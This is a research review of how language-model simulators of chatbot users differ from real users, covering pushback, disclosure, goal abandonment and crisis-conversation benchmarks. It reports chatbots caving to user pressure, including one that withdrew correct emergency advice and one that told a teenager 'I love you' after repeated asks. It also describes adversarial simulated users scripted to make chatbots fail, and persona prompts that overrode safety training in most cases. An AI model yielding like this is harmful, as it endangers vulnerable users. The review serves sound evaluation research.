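In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, two public collections of chatbot logs, and reduced each to a short task description, such as writing a CV for an accounts assistant. They had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. They then compared the overall mix of behaviour in the real and simulated conversations, rather than judging whether each conversation seemed realistic.

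Simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real users, expressed joy more often, and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Liu and colleagues measured the difference in feedback with the total variation distance, roughly the percentage of feedback labels that would have to change for the simulated and real mixes to match. It was 45 for GPT-4o-mini, about 27 for GPT-5.2, between 25 and 28 for Gemma 3, and only 7 for UserLM-8B, which had an advantage because its developers had trained it on WildChat.

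The other six simulators were three models, each playing either "a human user" or a persona written to suit the task. For GPT-4o-mini, the persona barely changed the feedback distance (45.4 without it, 45.3 with it). But personas made all three models disclose even more. GPT-5.2's users wrote 659 words per conversation without a persona and 2,102 with one, while real users wrote 150. Safety tests usually rely on detailed personas, so they may well have the same problem.

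Every real conversation included at least four user messages about a single task, so this data also leaves out people who gave up after one bad answer. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* includes 62 conversations about mental health, but the feedback distances above combine all 16 subject areas. In customer service, *TRACER* (2026) similarly describes real users as terse and revealing information bit by bit, while simulators are overly informative and "excessively" cooperative.

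### Simulators that push back too much

The main complication comes from Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* Huang searched WildChat for points where a user had stated a position and the assistant had then clearly disagreed (a challenge) or explicitly agreed (an endorsement). Each simulator wrote the next user message from the same conversation history. The main sample has 1,777 conversations in which both the real and the simulated user replied. A judge model then decided whether each message was pushback, without knowing who had written it. Pushback meant that the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

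Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator model, pushed back after 27.1% of both. Huang's "stance gap", D, is the difference in sensitivity between simulated and real users:

D = (simulated pushback after a challenge − simulated pushback after an endorsement) − (real pushback after a challenge − real pushback after an endorsement)

For Luna, D is (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2), or −12.3 percentage points. A negative D means the simulator's pushback changes less than people's when the assistant disagrees. D does not measure the overall level of pushback. Averaged over the two situations, Luna also pushed back 12.8 percentage points more often than people did.

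Huang tested four other simulator models. The human figures in the table vary slightly because the models didn't all cover the same conversations.

| Simulator model | After a challenge, simulated (real) | After an endorsement, simulated (real) | D, in points | Average excess pushback, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% (20.5%) | 27.1% (8.2%) | −12 | +13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% (19.7%) | 25.6% (7.9%) | −4 | +16 |
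| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% (21.4%) | 33.0% (9.4%) | +5 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% (21.2%) | 23.6% (9.4%) | +8 | +18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% (21.2%) | 7.1% (9.4%) | −5 | −5 |

Only Haiku gave way more than people did. Sonnet disputed half of all challenges, more than twice the human rate. Sonnet and Opus were far too argumentative overall, but they were more sensitive than Luna to the assistant's stance, and closer to real users in that sensitivity. The Claude figures come from about 200 conversations, so their exact values of D are uncertain.

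Luna's apparent insensitivity depends partly on how one classifies replies such as "I meant…". After a challenge, Luna said the assistant had misread the request in 21.2% of its messages, compared with 5.7% for real users. Huang had Claude read 40 of Luna's replies of this kind. About half reinterpreted the request, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned, and about half insisted on the original request in different words. If 30% to 50% of such replies are pushback, D shrinks to between −8 and −5 points. If all of them are, D becomes +3, indistinguishable from zero.

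If these replies count as pushback, Luna is even more resistant, pushing back 48.3% of the time after a challenge, compared with 26.2% for people. Luna's sensitivity is therefore in doubt, but it fairly clearly resists more than real users do. The difference may be somewhat smaller than measured, because the judge missed some curt messages in which real users sent the same request again. Huang also picked unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50, only about 8% to 10% of real users pushed back.

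### Checking facts instead of holding a position

Luna's pushback depended far more on whether the assistant was right than on whether it disagreed. Huang had a model judge whether each challenge, and each user position the assistant endorsed, was correct. The table shows how often users pushed back.

| What the assistant did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
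| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct position | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect position | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Claude read 20 conversations in which Luna, playing the user, had disputed the assistant's agreement with the user. In ten of them, Luna corrected the user's own claim, which none of the real users did. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it was wrong.

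Huang split the results by correctness only after planning the main test, and the model that judged correctness comes from the same family as Luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 of the challenges instead, real users also pushed back more often against incorrect challenges (27%) than correct ones (14%). The difference was still larger for Luna (50% and 25%).

Huang tried to make Luna more realistic by showing it three real users' replies from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. A control version showed it three random replies instead. Both versions lowered Luna's overall rate of pushback to about 24%, a little closer to people's rate. Neither made Luna noticeably more sensitive to being challenged, so the examples seem to have taught it how users write but not when they object.

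The other fix was to instruct Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On 360 conversations, this raised D by 11 points, and Luna's pushback now changed with the assistant's stance about as much as real users' did. Most of the gain came from Luna pushing back less often when the assistant endorsed an incorrect position (41.3%, down from 56.6%). Luna still disputed incorrect challenges almost as often as before (52.0%, down from 53.7%). The instructions therefore made Luna less likely to argue against its own side, but didn't stop the fact-checking. Huang acknowledges that Luna may simply have been following the instruction to react to agreement and disagreement.

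Huang's simulators argue too much, but those in customer service seem too agreeable. This is partly because the studies measure different things; a user can say thank you and still dispute the facts. The situations also differ. A τ-bench customer wants a refund or a new booking, while Huang chose conversations in which the user had an opinion to defend. Huang's simulator models are also newer. In addition, real users leave slightly more often after a challenge, but simulators rarely leave, so comparing replies leaves out people who rejected the challenge by ending the conversation. None of these studies separates the possible causes.

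### Abandoning the goal after a refusal

A simulated user can also resist for a while and then give up its goal entirely. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replayed real sessions in which people had worked with an assistant on apps, images and documents, using a model to simulate the person. In one session, a user writing in Azerbaijani wanted a music app and later an app for free phone calls. When the assistant explained that a calling app needs servers and that it couldn't build an installable app, the real user replied "ok".

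In the replay, the simulated user also switched to the calling app and told the assistant to stop explaining servers and just build it. When the assistant said again that it couldn't, the simulated user dropped both apps and asked for a simple calculator, which the real user had never mentioned.

The assistant refused for technical reasons, not on safety grounds, and the real user's "ok" might have meant acceptance or resignation. So it isn't clear that the simulated user gave in more easily. The simulated user was unrealistic in inventing a new errand, which the assistant could then complete. In a safety test, a simulated user who answered a refusal with a harmless new request would let the assistant avoid the difficult part of the conversation.

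Another simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 5, wanted an image of a payment card in 8K resolution. It noticed that the assistant's version was much smaller, but said it would "not insist" and approved it. The real user had asked for 8K repeatedly and never made that concession.

These hand-picked examples show that simulators can drop a goal or a requirement, but not how often they do. The same collection includes simulated users who were more demanding than the real ones. In replays, users simulated by a Terra model (the family that plays the teenagers in SAFE-Teen) included code in their messages about three and a half times as often as real users did. One real user complained that the colours in a gaming app weren't updating. In the replay, the simulated user named the programming error and told the assistant how to fix it. A user like this makes the assistant's job easier without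 being polite or agreeable, which fits the assistant bias Jeong and colleagues describe.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. One simulator had the most realistic overall behaviour, but a different simulator's reactions gave the ranking of nine assistants closest to the ranking based on real users' reactions.

### What carries over to safety conversations

The findings about simulated users' manner are the most likely to carry over to safety conversations. Simulators from several companies showed excess politeness, praise or disclosure when compared with paid participants in customer service and with ordinary chatbot users. An evaluator who gives a general-purpose model a detailed persona of someone in distress should expect it to reveal too much and thank the assistant too often, unless a check shows otherwise.

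These percentages don't carry over to conversations with distressed users. Neither a simulated customer nor a human participant playing the same part loses anything by adding bags to the wrong trip, because nobody is travelling, whereas someone who agrees to phone a crisis line may be afraid that the police will come. Even in online retail, the gap in success rates ranged from almost nothing to about 11 points depending on the human participants' dialect, so there is no reason to expect one correction to suit every group of distressed users.

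The direction of the error is also uncertain. The closest thing to a well-judged redirection in Huang's data is a correct challenge, and Luna pushed back against correct challenges about as often as people did (21.1% versus 19.3%). But the comparison is loose, because a redirection isn't mainly a dispute about facts. For example, a man who wants to get into his ex-girlfriend's email may still want to after agreeing with everything the assistant says about the law.

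Simulated users can also resist in medical conversations. In an example from *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots, a chatbot correctly treated a symptom as an emergency. The simulated patient played the symptom down without giving any new medical information, and the chatbot withdrew its advice. This is a useful test of the chatbot, but it doesn't show how often real patients would play down their symptoms in this way.

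Luna's habit of fact-checking could matter most in tests about delusions. Suppose a simulated user plays a man who believes that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts, and the assistant agrees with him. If the simulated user behaved like Luna, it might reject the idea, and the conversation would recover without the assistant's help. This is only an inference, since Huang didn't study delusions, but it suggests that a simulated user who argues too much can make a test too easy, as can one who agrees too much.

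Evaluators can reasonably suspect that a new simulator is over-cooperative, but they should measure this before correcting for it. With Huang's prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back 5 points less than real users, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back 26 points more. An instruction to be more stubborn might improve Haiku but would probably make Sonnet worse.

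## Do simulated users give way too easily in crisis and harmful-request conversations?

Perhaps, but there is little direct evidence. Researchers have published many results on how chatbots treat simulated users in crisis, but very few on how those users react to the chatbots. When a simulated user resists, it is usually because the designers told it to, so its resistance doesn't show what the simulator would do otherwise.

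Five evaluations from 2026 offer some information, including three mentioned earlier (VERA-MH, SAFE-Teen and Transluce's evaluation). The fourth is SIM-VAIL, from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*). Its simulated users each have one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania. The fifth is ImpactBench, from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026). It covers chatbots' effects on people more broadly, from learning to physical safety, so only part of it concerns crises.

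| Evaluation | Simulator model | Instructions that affect resistance | Length | Realism check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 3 | How openly to disclose (low, moderate or high) | Up to 20 turns or 4,000 words | Clinicians read whole conversations |
| SIM-VAIL | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Keep steering towards a risky aim | Up to 10 exchanges, median 8 | Doctors read single messages |
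| Transluce | Not named in the announcement | Personas, many of them difficult edge cases | About 20 messages on average | Human labels, automated checks and data on real use |
| SAFE-Teen | GPT-5.6 Terra | Accept or decline help; accept a limit, rephrase or push back | Up to 20 exchanges | Clinicians compared two simulators |
| ImpactBench | Claude Sonnet 5 | Persist and change approach after deflection | Up to 6 exchanges | The project's own experts read 86 conversations |

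An exchange is one user message and the chatbot's reply. The average for Transluce is its roughly one million messages divided by its roughly 50,000 conversations.

### What clinicians noticed in VERA-MH

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three simulator models each play ten personas with three chatbots, producing 90 conversations. Six clinicians from Spring Health, whose staff developed VERA-MH, rated the conversations, with three clinicians reading each one. The researchers excluded one clinician's ratings of the simulated users because that clinician had helped write the personas.

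The clinicians found the characters more believable than their messages. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how realistically the user came across as someone with mental-health concerns at 3.43 on average, and how realistically the user communicated at 2.89. The communication score ranged from 2.52 when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user to 3.21 when Gemini 3 did.

In informal comments, the clinicians said repetition was the least realistic thing about the users' messages. Bentley and colleagues mention no complaints that users accepted help too readily. This is only weak evidence that the users reacted realistically, because the rating form didn't ask about that. Of its four questions about the user, two covered realism in general, one covered suicide risk, and one covered disclosure. A clinician who thought a user was far too grateful could have lowered the communication score, but that score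 would look the same as one lowered for repetition.

VERA-MH's designers had found an earlier simulated user too forthcoming, but later ratings don't clearly show the same problem. Clinicians' ratings of how much the user disclosed matched the persona's instructions only 36.5% of the time. When they differed, clinicians rated the user as disclosing more than instructed 58 times and less 55 times. The simulators therefore followed these instructions poorly, but they didn't consistently disclose too much. Real people might still disclose less than the personas called for.

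The simulated users also tended to seem at lower risk of suicide than the designers intended. The clinicians' risk rating differed from the persona's assigned level in 59 of 208 cases and was lower in 53 of those. The users may have calmed down as soon as the chatbot offered support, they may have only hinted at suicidal thoughts, or the clinicians may have defined high risk more strictly than the designers did. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

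Bentley and colleagues list "refusal to engage with resources" among the communication patterns that future work must check for, so their validation doesn't establish that VERA-MH includes enough simulated users who turn down help. The most direct observation of over-cooperativeness comes from the designers' earlier concept paper, published in 2025, which reports that early simulated users thanked the chatbot profusely. The designers had read the transcripts, so their observation deserves some weight, but it concerns a prototype and doesn't show how often real users would have done the same.

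### Realism ratings rarely cover reactions

SIM-VAIL's users scored much better than VERA-MH's. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States rate the users' messages for realism. The average rating was 4.14 out of 5, and about 80% of ratings were a 4 or a 5.

The doctors had an easier task, however. They read one user message and the chatbot's reply, but not the chatbot message the user was answering. Without it, they couldn't tell whether the user had just given way to a suggestion, let alone whether a real person would have. They also couldn't notice repetition, which was the main complaint about VERA-MH. The difference between 4.14 and 2.89 may be due more to how much of the conversation the raters saw than to the quality of the simulators.

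Weilnhammer and colleagues added these ratings during peer review. According to the journal's peer review file, the editors had asked for a broader assessment of "the realism of the simulated conversations", and one reviewer found the conclusions unpersuasive without human validation. That reviewer later called the doctors' ratings "powerful", though the doctors rated messages rather than conversations. Another reviewer pointed out that people with the same condition express it differently depending on their gender, ethnicity and education, and the researchers agreed that their personas leave out most of this variation. None of the three reviewers asked whether the simulated users gave way too easily.

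SAFE-Teen's clinicians read a small number of whole conversations. To choose a simulator, Mock and colleagues collected 12 clinician ratings of five conversations in which GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager. Seven ratings were "very realistic" and five were "mostly realistic". The clinicians considered whether the teenager fitted the persona, made sense, repeated things or disclosed something implausible. Clinicians also rated the teenager's realism in 30 more conversations, but no teenagers checked the replies.

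ImpactBench's raters had the most relevant instructions. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked ten of their own experts whether the user's intentions and responses stayed plausible throughout, and whether changes of tone or repeated requests seemed contrived. The experts rated 70 of 86 conversations as somewhat or very realistic, and said the user put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 61 of 86. If these were the same 86 conversations, at least 45 were rated both realistic and high-pressure.

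This is some evidence that a persistent simulated user can be believable, at least to the people running the project. But the experts judged users instructed to persist, on topics that ranged well beyond mental health, so their judgments don't show whether an ordinary simulator gives up too soon.

### Users who have orders to keep pressing

Weilnhammer and colleagues publish the full instructions for SIM-VAIL's simulated users. A general instruction tells the simulator to "steer the interaction toward the given intent without ever stating your goal explicitly", and one of 30 scenarios supplies the details. In one scenario, a user with depression keeps inviting the chatbot to agree that nothing is really wrong and no help is needed. In another, a user who fears persecution wants reassurance but avoids "evidence, alternative explanations, or help-seeking".

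None of the scenarios includes instructions for what to do if the chatbot offers a crisis-line number. A simulated user could accept the number politely and still follow its instructions by returning to the subject in the next message, but it can't easily give up its aim. SIM-VAIL is therefore a poor place to look for users who drop their goals by default, though it can be used to test whether redirection has any effect on a user instructed to resist it.

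One reviewer believed that the chatbot and the user were influencing each other but thought the evidence didn't yet show it. To test this, the reviewer suggested replacing one of the chatbot's messages with a calmer one to see whether the user calmed down too. Weilnhammer and colleagues found about 500 conversations in which the chatbot had written a seriously concerning reply, and had a model rewrite that reply to be safer, for example by setting a boundary or gently slowing the user down. The simulator then wrote the user's next message twice, once after the original reply and once after the safer one.

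After the safer reply, the simulated users appeared much more challenged (up 3.25 points on the researchers' score) but pushed towards their aim only slightly less forcefully (down 0.12 points). The simulator seems to have responded to the redirection without giving way much.

This analysis has serious limits as a measure of the simulator's natural behaviour. Weilnhammer and colleagues told the reviewers that the result is hard to interpret because the simulated user was still instructed to keep pressing. They called the analysis exploratory and said that a conclusive one would need realistic simulators and a validated way to score what users do. It also includes no real people for comparison, so we can't tell whether a change of 0.12 points is too small, too large or about right.

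SIM-VAIL's shorter conversations aren't evidence of users giving way either. The simulator could stop before the tenth exchange if it judged the test complete. An earlier version of the paper, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), explains that this happened when the simulator judged that the chatbot had violated a policy. An early ending therefore suggests that the chatbot gave way, not the user. When the researchers continued these conversations to ten exchanges, the average score for concerning chatbot behaviour rose by only 0.23 points on a ten-point scale.

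ImpactBench also encourages its simulated users to persist and to change their approach if the chatbot deflects. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give the simulator a persona, an ordinary reason for seeking help, and a hidden goal of making the chatbot fail. The simulator writes a private plan before each message. At certain points it must also make a specific move, such as repeating a request more urgently or disputing the last reply. For example, a student choosing between two courses presses the chatbot to decide for them, and mentions in the third message that the enrolment deadline is close.

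### What Transluce checked

Transluce was unusually well placed to compare simulated users with real ones because it had anonymized data on real use from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its 157 simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic. It checked the simulated users' reliability using this data, human labelling and automated diagnostics.

Transluce's announcement doesn't report how the simulated users reacted to redirection, so it doesn't show whether they accepted help at a realistic rate. Data on what real users ask about, how long their messages are and how directly they mention suicide would help in simulating the opening of a conversation. But checking whether the reactions are realistic requires examples of what real users wrote after a chatbot suggested outside help.

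These reactions matter a great deal in Transluce's test. It found that newer models connect users with human support much more often than older ones did, so the simulated users must have received many referrals. Transluce has released all the transcripts and personas, so other researchers could count how often the users accepted referrals. But Transluce designed many of the 157 users as difficult edge cases, so even a realistic acceptance rate among them could differ from the rate among typical users in crisis.

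### Why scripted resistance is indirect evidence

The fact that designers tell simulated users to resist doesn't show that the users would be too compliant without the instruction. Some designers may well have added it because they saw that problem, but there are other good reasons to script resistance, such as making sure that every test includes it.

One reason to script difficult users is that they reveal more about a chatbot. An evaluator with money for 1,000 conversations may prefer to spend it on people who turn down help, even if the simulator already produces a realistic number of them. Another reason is to compare chatbots fairly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues schedule moments of pressure so that every chatbot faces the same critical points. Mock and colleagues want to compare a teenager who accepts help with one who declines it in an otherwise identical conversation, which requires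 deciding the teenager's answer in advance. They also list several other recent evaluations that deliberately vary the user's behaviour, for example by adding pressure or having the user play down their symptoms. Neither team justifies its script by reporting that its users gave in too easily without one.

When a script decides whether a simulated user accepts help, it also prevents us from seeing how easily the user would have given way. Mock and colleagues made 4,931 comparisons between simulated teenagers who accepted help and those who declined it. Their design set the even split, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Terra would have accepted without a script. The audit by Nepal and colleagues has the same limitation because its user is scripted to decline every referral.

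Writing an instruction also doesn't guarantee that the simulator follows it. VERA-MH's personas specified how much to disclose, but clinicians agreed with the specified level only about a third of the time. Mock and colleagues had a model check whether the simulated teenager disclosed as much as planned, and let the simulator try again up to three times if not. They don't describe a similar check for whether the teenager accepted or declined help as planned. An agreeable simulator might turn an instruction to decline outside help into a polite "maybe later", which is much easier for a chatbot to handle.

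A direct test would be to run the same personas with and without the instruction to resist, then compare both sets of reactions with those of real people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did part of this on 48 scenarios and found failures in 39.8% of conversations when the simulator had adversarial guidance and 35.9% when it didn't. The difference of 3.9 percentage points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 12.0).

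The experiment is too imprecise to show whether the default user is compliant or already stubborn enough. The difference might have been larger if Claude Sonnet 5 always gave in immediately without the guidance, but the experiment counted the chatbot's failures rather than the user's concessions, and many chatbots may fail before the user has to insist on anything.

Without the scheduled moments of pressure, repeated runs of the same scenario differed more often in whether the user covered the planned objectives (18.9% of the time, compared with 6.1%). This doesn't mean that the simulator gave up its goals, because a user can also miss an objective by wandering off the subject or running out of messages.

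*Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025) offers stronger, though still indirect, evidence that ordinary simulators are too easy on mental-health chatbots. Researchers gave a simulator extra training to play the user, partly by pitting it against a second model that judged its realism. Simulators with extra training exposed far more chatbot failures than those without it. Across versions of the chatbot, the failure rates measured with the final simulator also correlated strongly with real failure rates.

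Unlike any of the five evaluations, this comparison involves real failures in the right kind of conversation. But it measures the result of the user's behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. An untrained simulator might expose few failures because it accepts every suggestion, explains its problems too clearly, or raises too narrow a range of problems.

### How long does a harmful goal survive a refusal?

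In principle, an evaluator could easily test whether simulated users drop a harmful goal after one refusal. The assistant would refuse every time, and the evaluator would count the refusals before the user stops asking. The simulator would need a goal but no instruction to persist, and a reworded request for the same thing would have to count as asking again.

SAFE-Teen has the most relevant conversations, but its designers decide how the teenager reacts when the chatbot sets a limit. Mock and colleagues made 6,175 comparisons between copies of the same conversation with different reactions. Their main failure rates don't depend on how common each reaction is among real teenagers, because they count a chatbot as failing a criterion if it fails in any copy.

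The transcripts do show that a simulator can hold on to a goal for a long time. In one of them, a 14-year-old who has talked to the chatbot every night for ten months asks it to say "I love you". The chatbot explains that it has no feelings and encourages the teenager to confide in someone, but the teenager doesn't want to tell anyone. The teenager keeps asking, with small changes, and the chatbot says it on the seventh request. The simulator was presumably following a script that called for pushback, but the example still rules out the strongest version of the complaint, that simulators can't keep resisting.

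SIM-VAIL's simulated users mostly seek approval, reassurance or closeness rather than dangerous information. Weilnhammer and colleagues forbid them to ask for explicit methods or detailed plans for self-harm, violence or crime. Having these goals probably makes it easier for the users to persist. They can keep seeking approval through ordinary conversation, whereas a user who wants a specific piece of information may have little left to say after a clear "no". Results for one kind of goal may therefore not apply to the other.

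Because ImpactBench conversations are limited to six exchanges, a simulated user who is still pressing in the sixth might have stopped in the seventh or continued for another fifty. Recording six exchanges as the point where the user gave up would underestimate how long the user would pursue the goal. It would be better to report such users as "still asking at the end" and compare them with real users over the same number of messages.

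Evaluators also have to distinguish a character who gives up from a simulator model that refuses to play the character. The simulator refused in only one of VERA-MH's 90 conversations, but this could be more common when the role requires openly harmful requests. If the simulator steps out of the role to say it can't continue, the assistant under test hasn't persuaded it, and a judge who scores the conversation as a successful refusal by the assistant credits it for something the simulator did.

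The clearest example so far of a simulated user abandoning a goal comes from an ordinary task, in which the user gave up on two apps after a technical refusal and asked for a calculator instead. This shows that simulated users can abandon a goal, but not how often they abandon harmful ones or whether they do so more often than people do.

### How good is the evidence for each claim?

The best evidence would be a measured comparison of simulated users with real people in similar conversations. The next best would be expert judgements of the specific behaviour, then reports from designers who noticed it in their own transcripts. The weakest is inference from other behaviour or other tasks. For safety conversations, all three claims currently rest on the last two kinds.

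| Claimed behaviour | Closest evidence from safety conversations | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting redirection | SIM-VAIL's users eased off only slightly after a safer reply, but had instructions to keep pressing | Inferred |
| Dropping the goal after one refusal | Users in SAFE-Teen and ImpactBench had instructions about whether to persist | Inferred, mostly from ordinary tasks |
| Welcoming hotlines | VERA-MH's designers noticed that early users thanked the chatbot profusely | Reported by designers for gratitude in general, inferred for hotlines |

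Transluce's information about real users could raise these grades if it includes their reactions to referrals.

The most plausible claim seems to be that simulated users are too warm towards hotlines, because simulators were too polite or too positive in several comparisons with real people on ordinary tasks, and there is no obvious reason a crisis would change that. But thanking the chatbot can be realistic. Most Koko users who answered the follow-up approved of the bot, though few of those asked had said they were very likely to use a crisis service. Warm thanks are therefore suspicious when they come with a promise to call.

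Whether simulators accept redirection too often is harder to predict and probably depends on the model. It did in Huang's comparison, where Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less than real users and four newer models pushed back more. An evaluator who chose a simulator because clinicians liked how it texts would have little idea whether it pushes back too little or too much.

The claim that simulated users drop harmful goals too easily has the least support. Newer models can insist on a point more than people do, and SAFE-Teen's simulated teenager kept asking for the same three words through repeated refusals. But a simulator might readily dispute a fact and still give up a harmful goal. Instructions to persist may hide this weakness in the tests where it would matter most.

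## Why do simulators give way, and is assistant training to blame?

Assistant training is probably part of the reason, but nobody has shown that it makes simulated users accept redirection or referrals. A few studies comparing the same model before and after post-training find that the post-trained version writes less like a real user and reveals too much, but they don't measure how often the simulated user gives in. Thin personas, stopping rules and other features of a test could also produce agreeable users, whatever the model's training.

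### How assistant training could make users agreeable

A model learns to imitate all sorts of people before its developers train it as an assistant. The hypothesis is that the assistant training still affects the model when it plays the user, in three steps.

1. Post-training rewards replies that are polite, complete and safe. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that it also gives the model a single consistent voice, which varies much less with context than human writing does.
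2. An instruction to play the user overrides these habits only partly.
3. When the assistant under test makes a suggestion, agreeing is polite and moves the task forward, so the simulated user tends to agree.

Naous and colleagues tested how well models stay in the user's role. Their simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question in 61% of 2,000 conversations, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 20%.

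In another of their tests, which resembles a redirection, the simulated user asks a factual question, such as who sang a particular song, and the assistant says it isn't sure and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. GPT-4o kept pursuing its question 71% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 89%. The test has no figures for real users, and many people would drop a trivia question, so 71% isn't necessarily too low.

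The effect could be stronger in safety conversations. Developers train assistants to recommend crisis lines and steer people away from harm. A simulated user who answers "okay, I'll call them" is accepting advice that the same model would give as an assistant, so the model's politeness training and safety training both favour that answer. This is conjecture, because researchers have studied assistant bias in simulated users who want tutoring, trivia, code or travel plans, but not in users who are deciding whether to accept help in a crisis.

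Playing a distressed man who gladly takes the crisis number can be over-cooperative, whereas refusing to play him at all is a separate problem.

### The user role vector

Jeong and colleagues looked for assistant bias inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait or role, and can then steer the model by shifting its activations along that direction.

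To find the direction for "user", they took 720 real chatbot conversations, 30 from each of 24 categories. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, wrote a paragraph reflecting on each conversation from the user's point of view and another from the assistant's. Both paragraphs concern the same conversation, so subtracting one from the other should cancel out the topic and leave the role. The researchers discarded paragraphs that didn't represent the right role, recorded the activations at the first word of the others, and averaged the differences:

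v = (1/N) × Σ [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

Here d is a conversation, N is the number of conversations, and h is the list of activations at one layer. The result, v, is the user role vector. To steer the model, they add a scaled copy of v to the activations at that layer:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so α sets the size of the push relative to the activations. α was capped at 0.3 because stronger steering produced very short messages that mostly repeated the task.

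Steering made the model's requests shorter and more casual. Their average score for resemblance to real users' style, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.51 to 3.76 at the layer used most. Steering the opposite way lowered it to 1.05.

They also tested whether steering makes a model more ready to leave a conversation. The model read 735 real conversations and predicted after each chatbot reply whether the user would stop there. Some of these conversations had ended normally, and others after the chatbot failed, for example by misunderstanding the request.

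| Steering (α) | Predicted to leave, all conversations | After a normal ending | After a chatbot failure | Exact turn correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 51.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 52.2% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 5.4% |
| 0.2 | 55.8% | 41.0% | 58.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 66.8% | 56.0% | 68.5% | 4.4% |

The rise in quitting from 48.4% to 66.8% does not fix the problem of simulated users who never leave, because the additional departures came too early. Every real user in this set stayed for eight exchanges, but at the strongest steering setting about 15% of simulated users left after the first reply. Steering also halved the gap in quitting rates between conversations that went wrong and those that ended well, from 24.8 points to 12.5, so quitting depended less on what the assistant had done.

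Models also differed widely without steering. GPT 5.4 predicted that 26.0% of users would leave and Gemini 3 Flash predicted 59.4%, although both are post-trained assistants. Post-training evidently doesn't bias every model equally.

Jeong and colleagues then compared the user role vector with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most pointed away from the user vector, and "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" did so most strongly. This fits the hypothesis, though the similarities were modest. A few traits pointed towards the user vector, including "patient" and "deferential". "Deferential" fits the hypothesis poorly, because over-cooperative simulated users defer to the assistant's judgement.

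At the strongest steering setting in a mathematics-tutoring test, a simulated student's expressions of doubt, misunderstandings, mistakes and questions were on average 17.9 percentage points more common than those of real students. Steering didn't cause all of the excess. By the same calculation from the researchers' figures, the unsteered student was already about 7 points too high, mainly because it asked a question in 75.1% of its messages, compared with 37.1% for real students. Strong steering also made individual personas less distinct. When a judge ranked four versions of a conversation by how clearly the student showed an assigned trait, the most strongly steered version came last most often.

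Without steering, the model's activation along the vector weakened as conversations went on, with all four kinds of persona prompt. This suggests that a simulated user gradually returns to the assistant's manner. If so, simulated users should give way more readily late in a conversation. But activation is a weak guide to how a user interacts. Its correlation with realistic interaction was only 0.20, compared with 0.52 for realistic writing style.

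All the models in these experiments had already been post-trained. The results therefore show that post-trained models represent the two roles differently, and that pushing a model towards the user's role changes its behaviour. They can't show that post-training created the bias, because the models might have had it beforehand.

### The assistant direction exists before post-training

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied base models, which have not been post-trained. They first had three post-trained models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' activations. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant. They defined the "assistant axis" as the model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average activation across the characters.

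They then took this axis from post-trained models and used it to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When they steered towards the assistant end, the base models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive and professional roles such as therapist or consultant. The models also more often described themselves with words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful".

So pretraining already gives a model the material for an agreeable character. Post-training seems to make that character the default, but in the researchers' words it "only loosely tethers" the model to that character. A base model might also write an over-cooperative user if the conversation so far reads like one between two considerate people.

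Other results from this work give mixed evidence on the conjecture about safety conversations. Lu and colleagues prompted post-trained models to adopt a harmful persona and then asked a harmful question. Steering the models towards the assistant made their answers safer, usually without an outright refusal. For instance, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. A simulated user might behave similarly if assistant training pulled the character towards safe choices.

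But without steering, the persona prompts overcame most of the safety training. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the question alone. The prompts were chosen for this purpose, so an ordinary persona may have less effect, but a role prompt can evidently change much more than tone.

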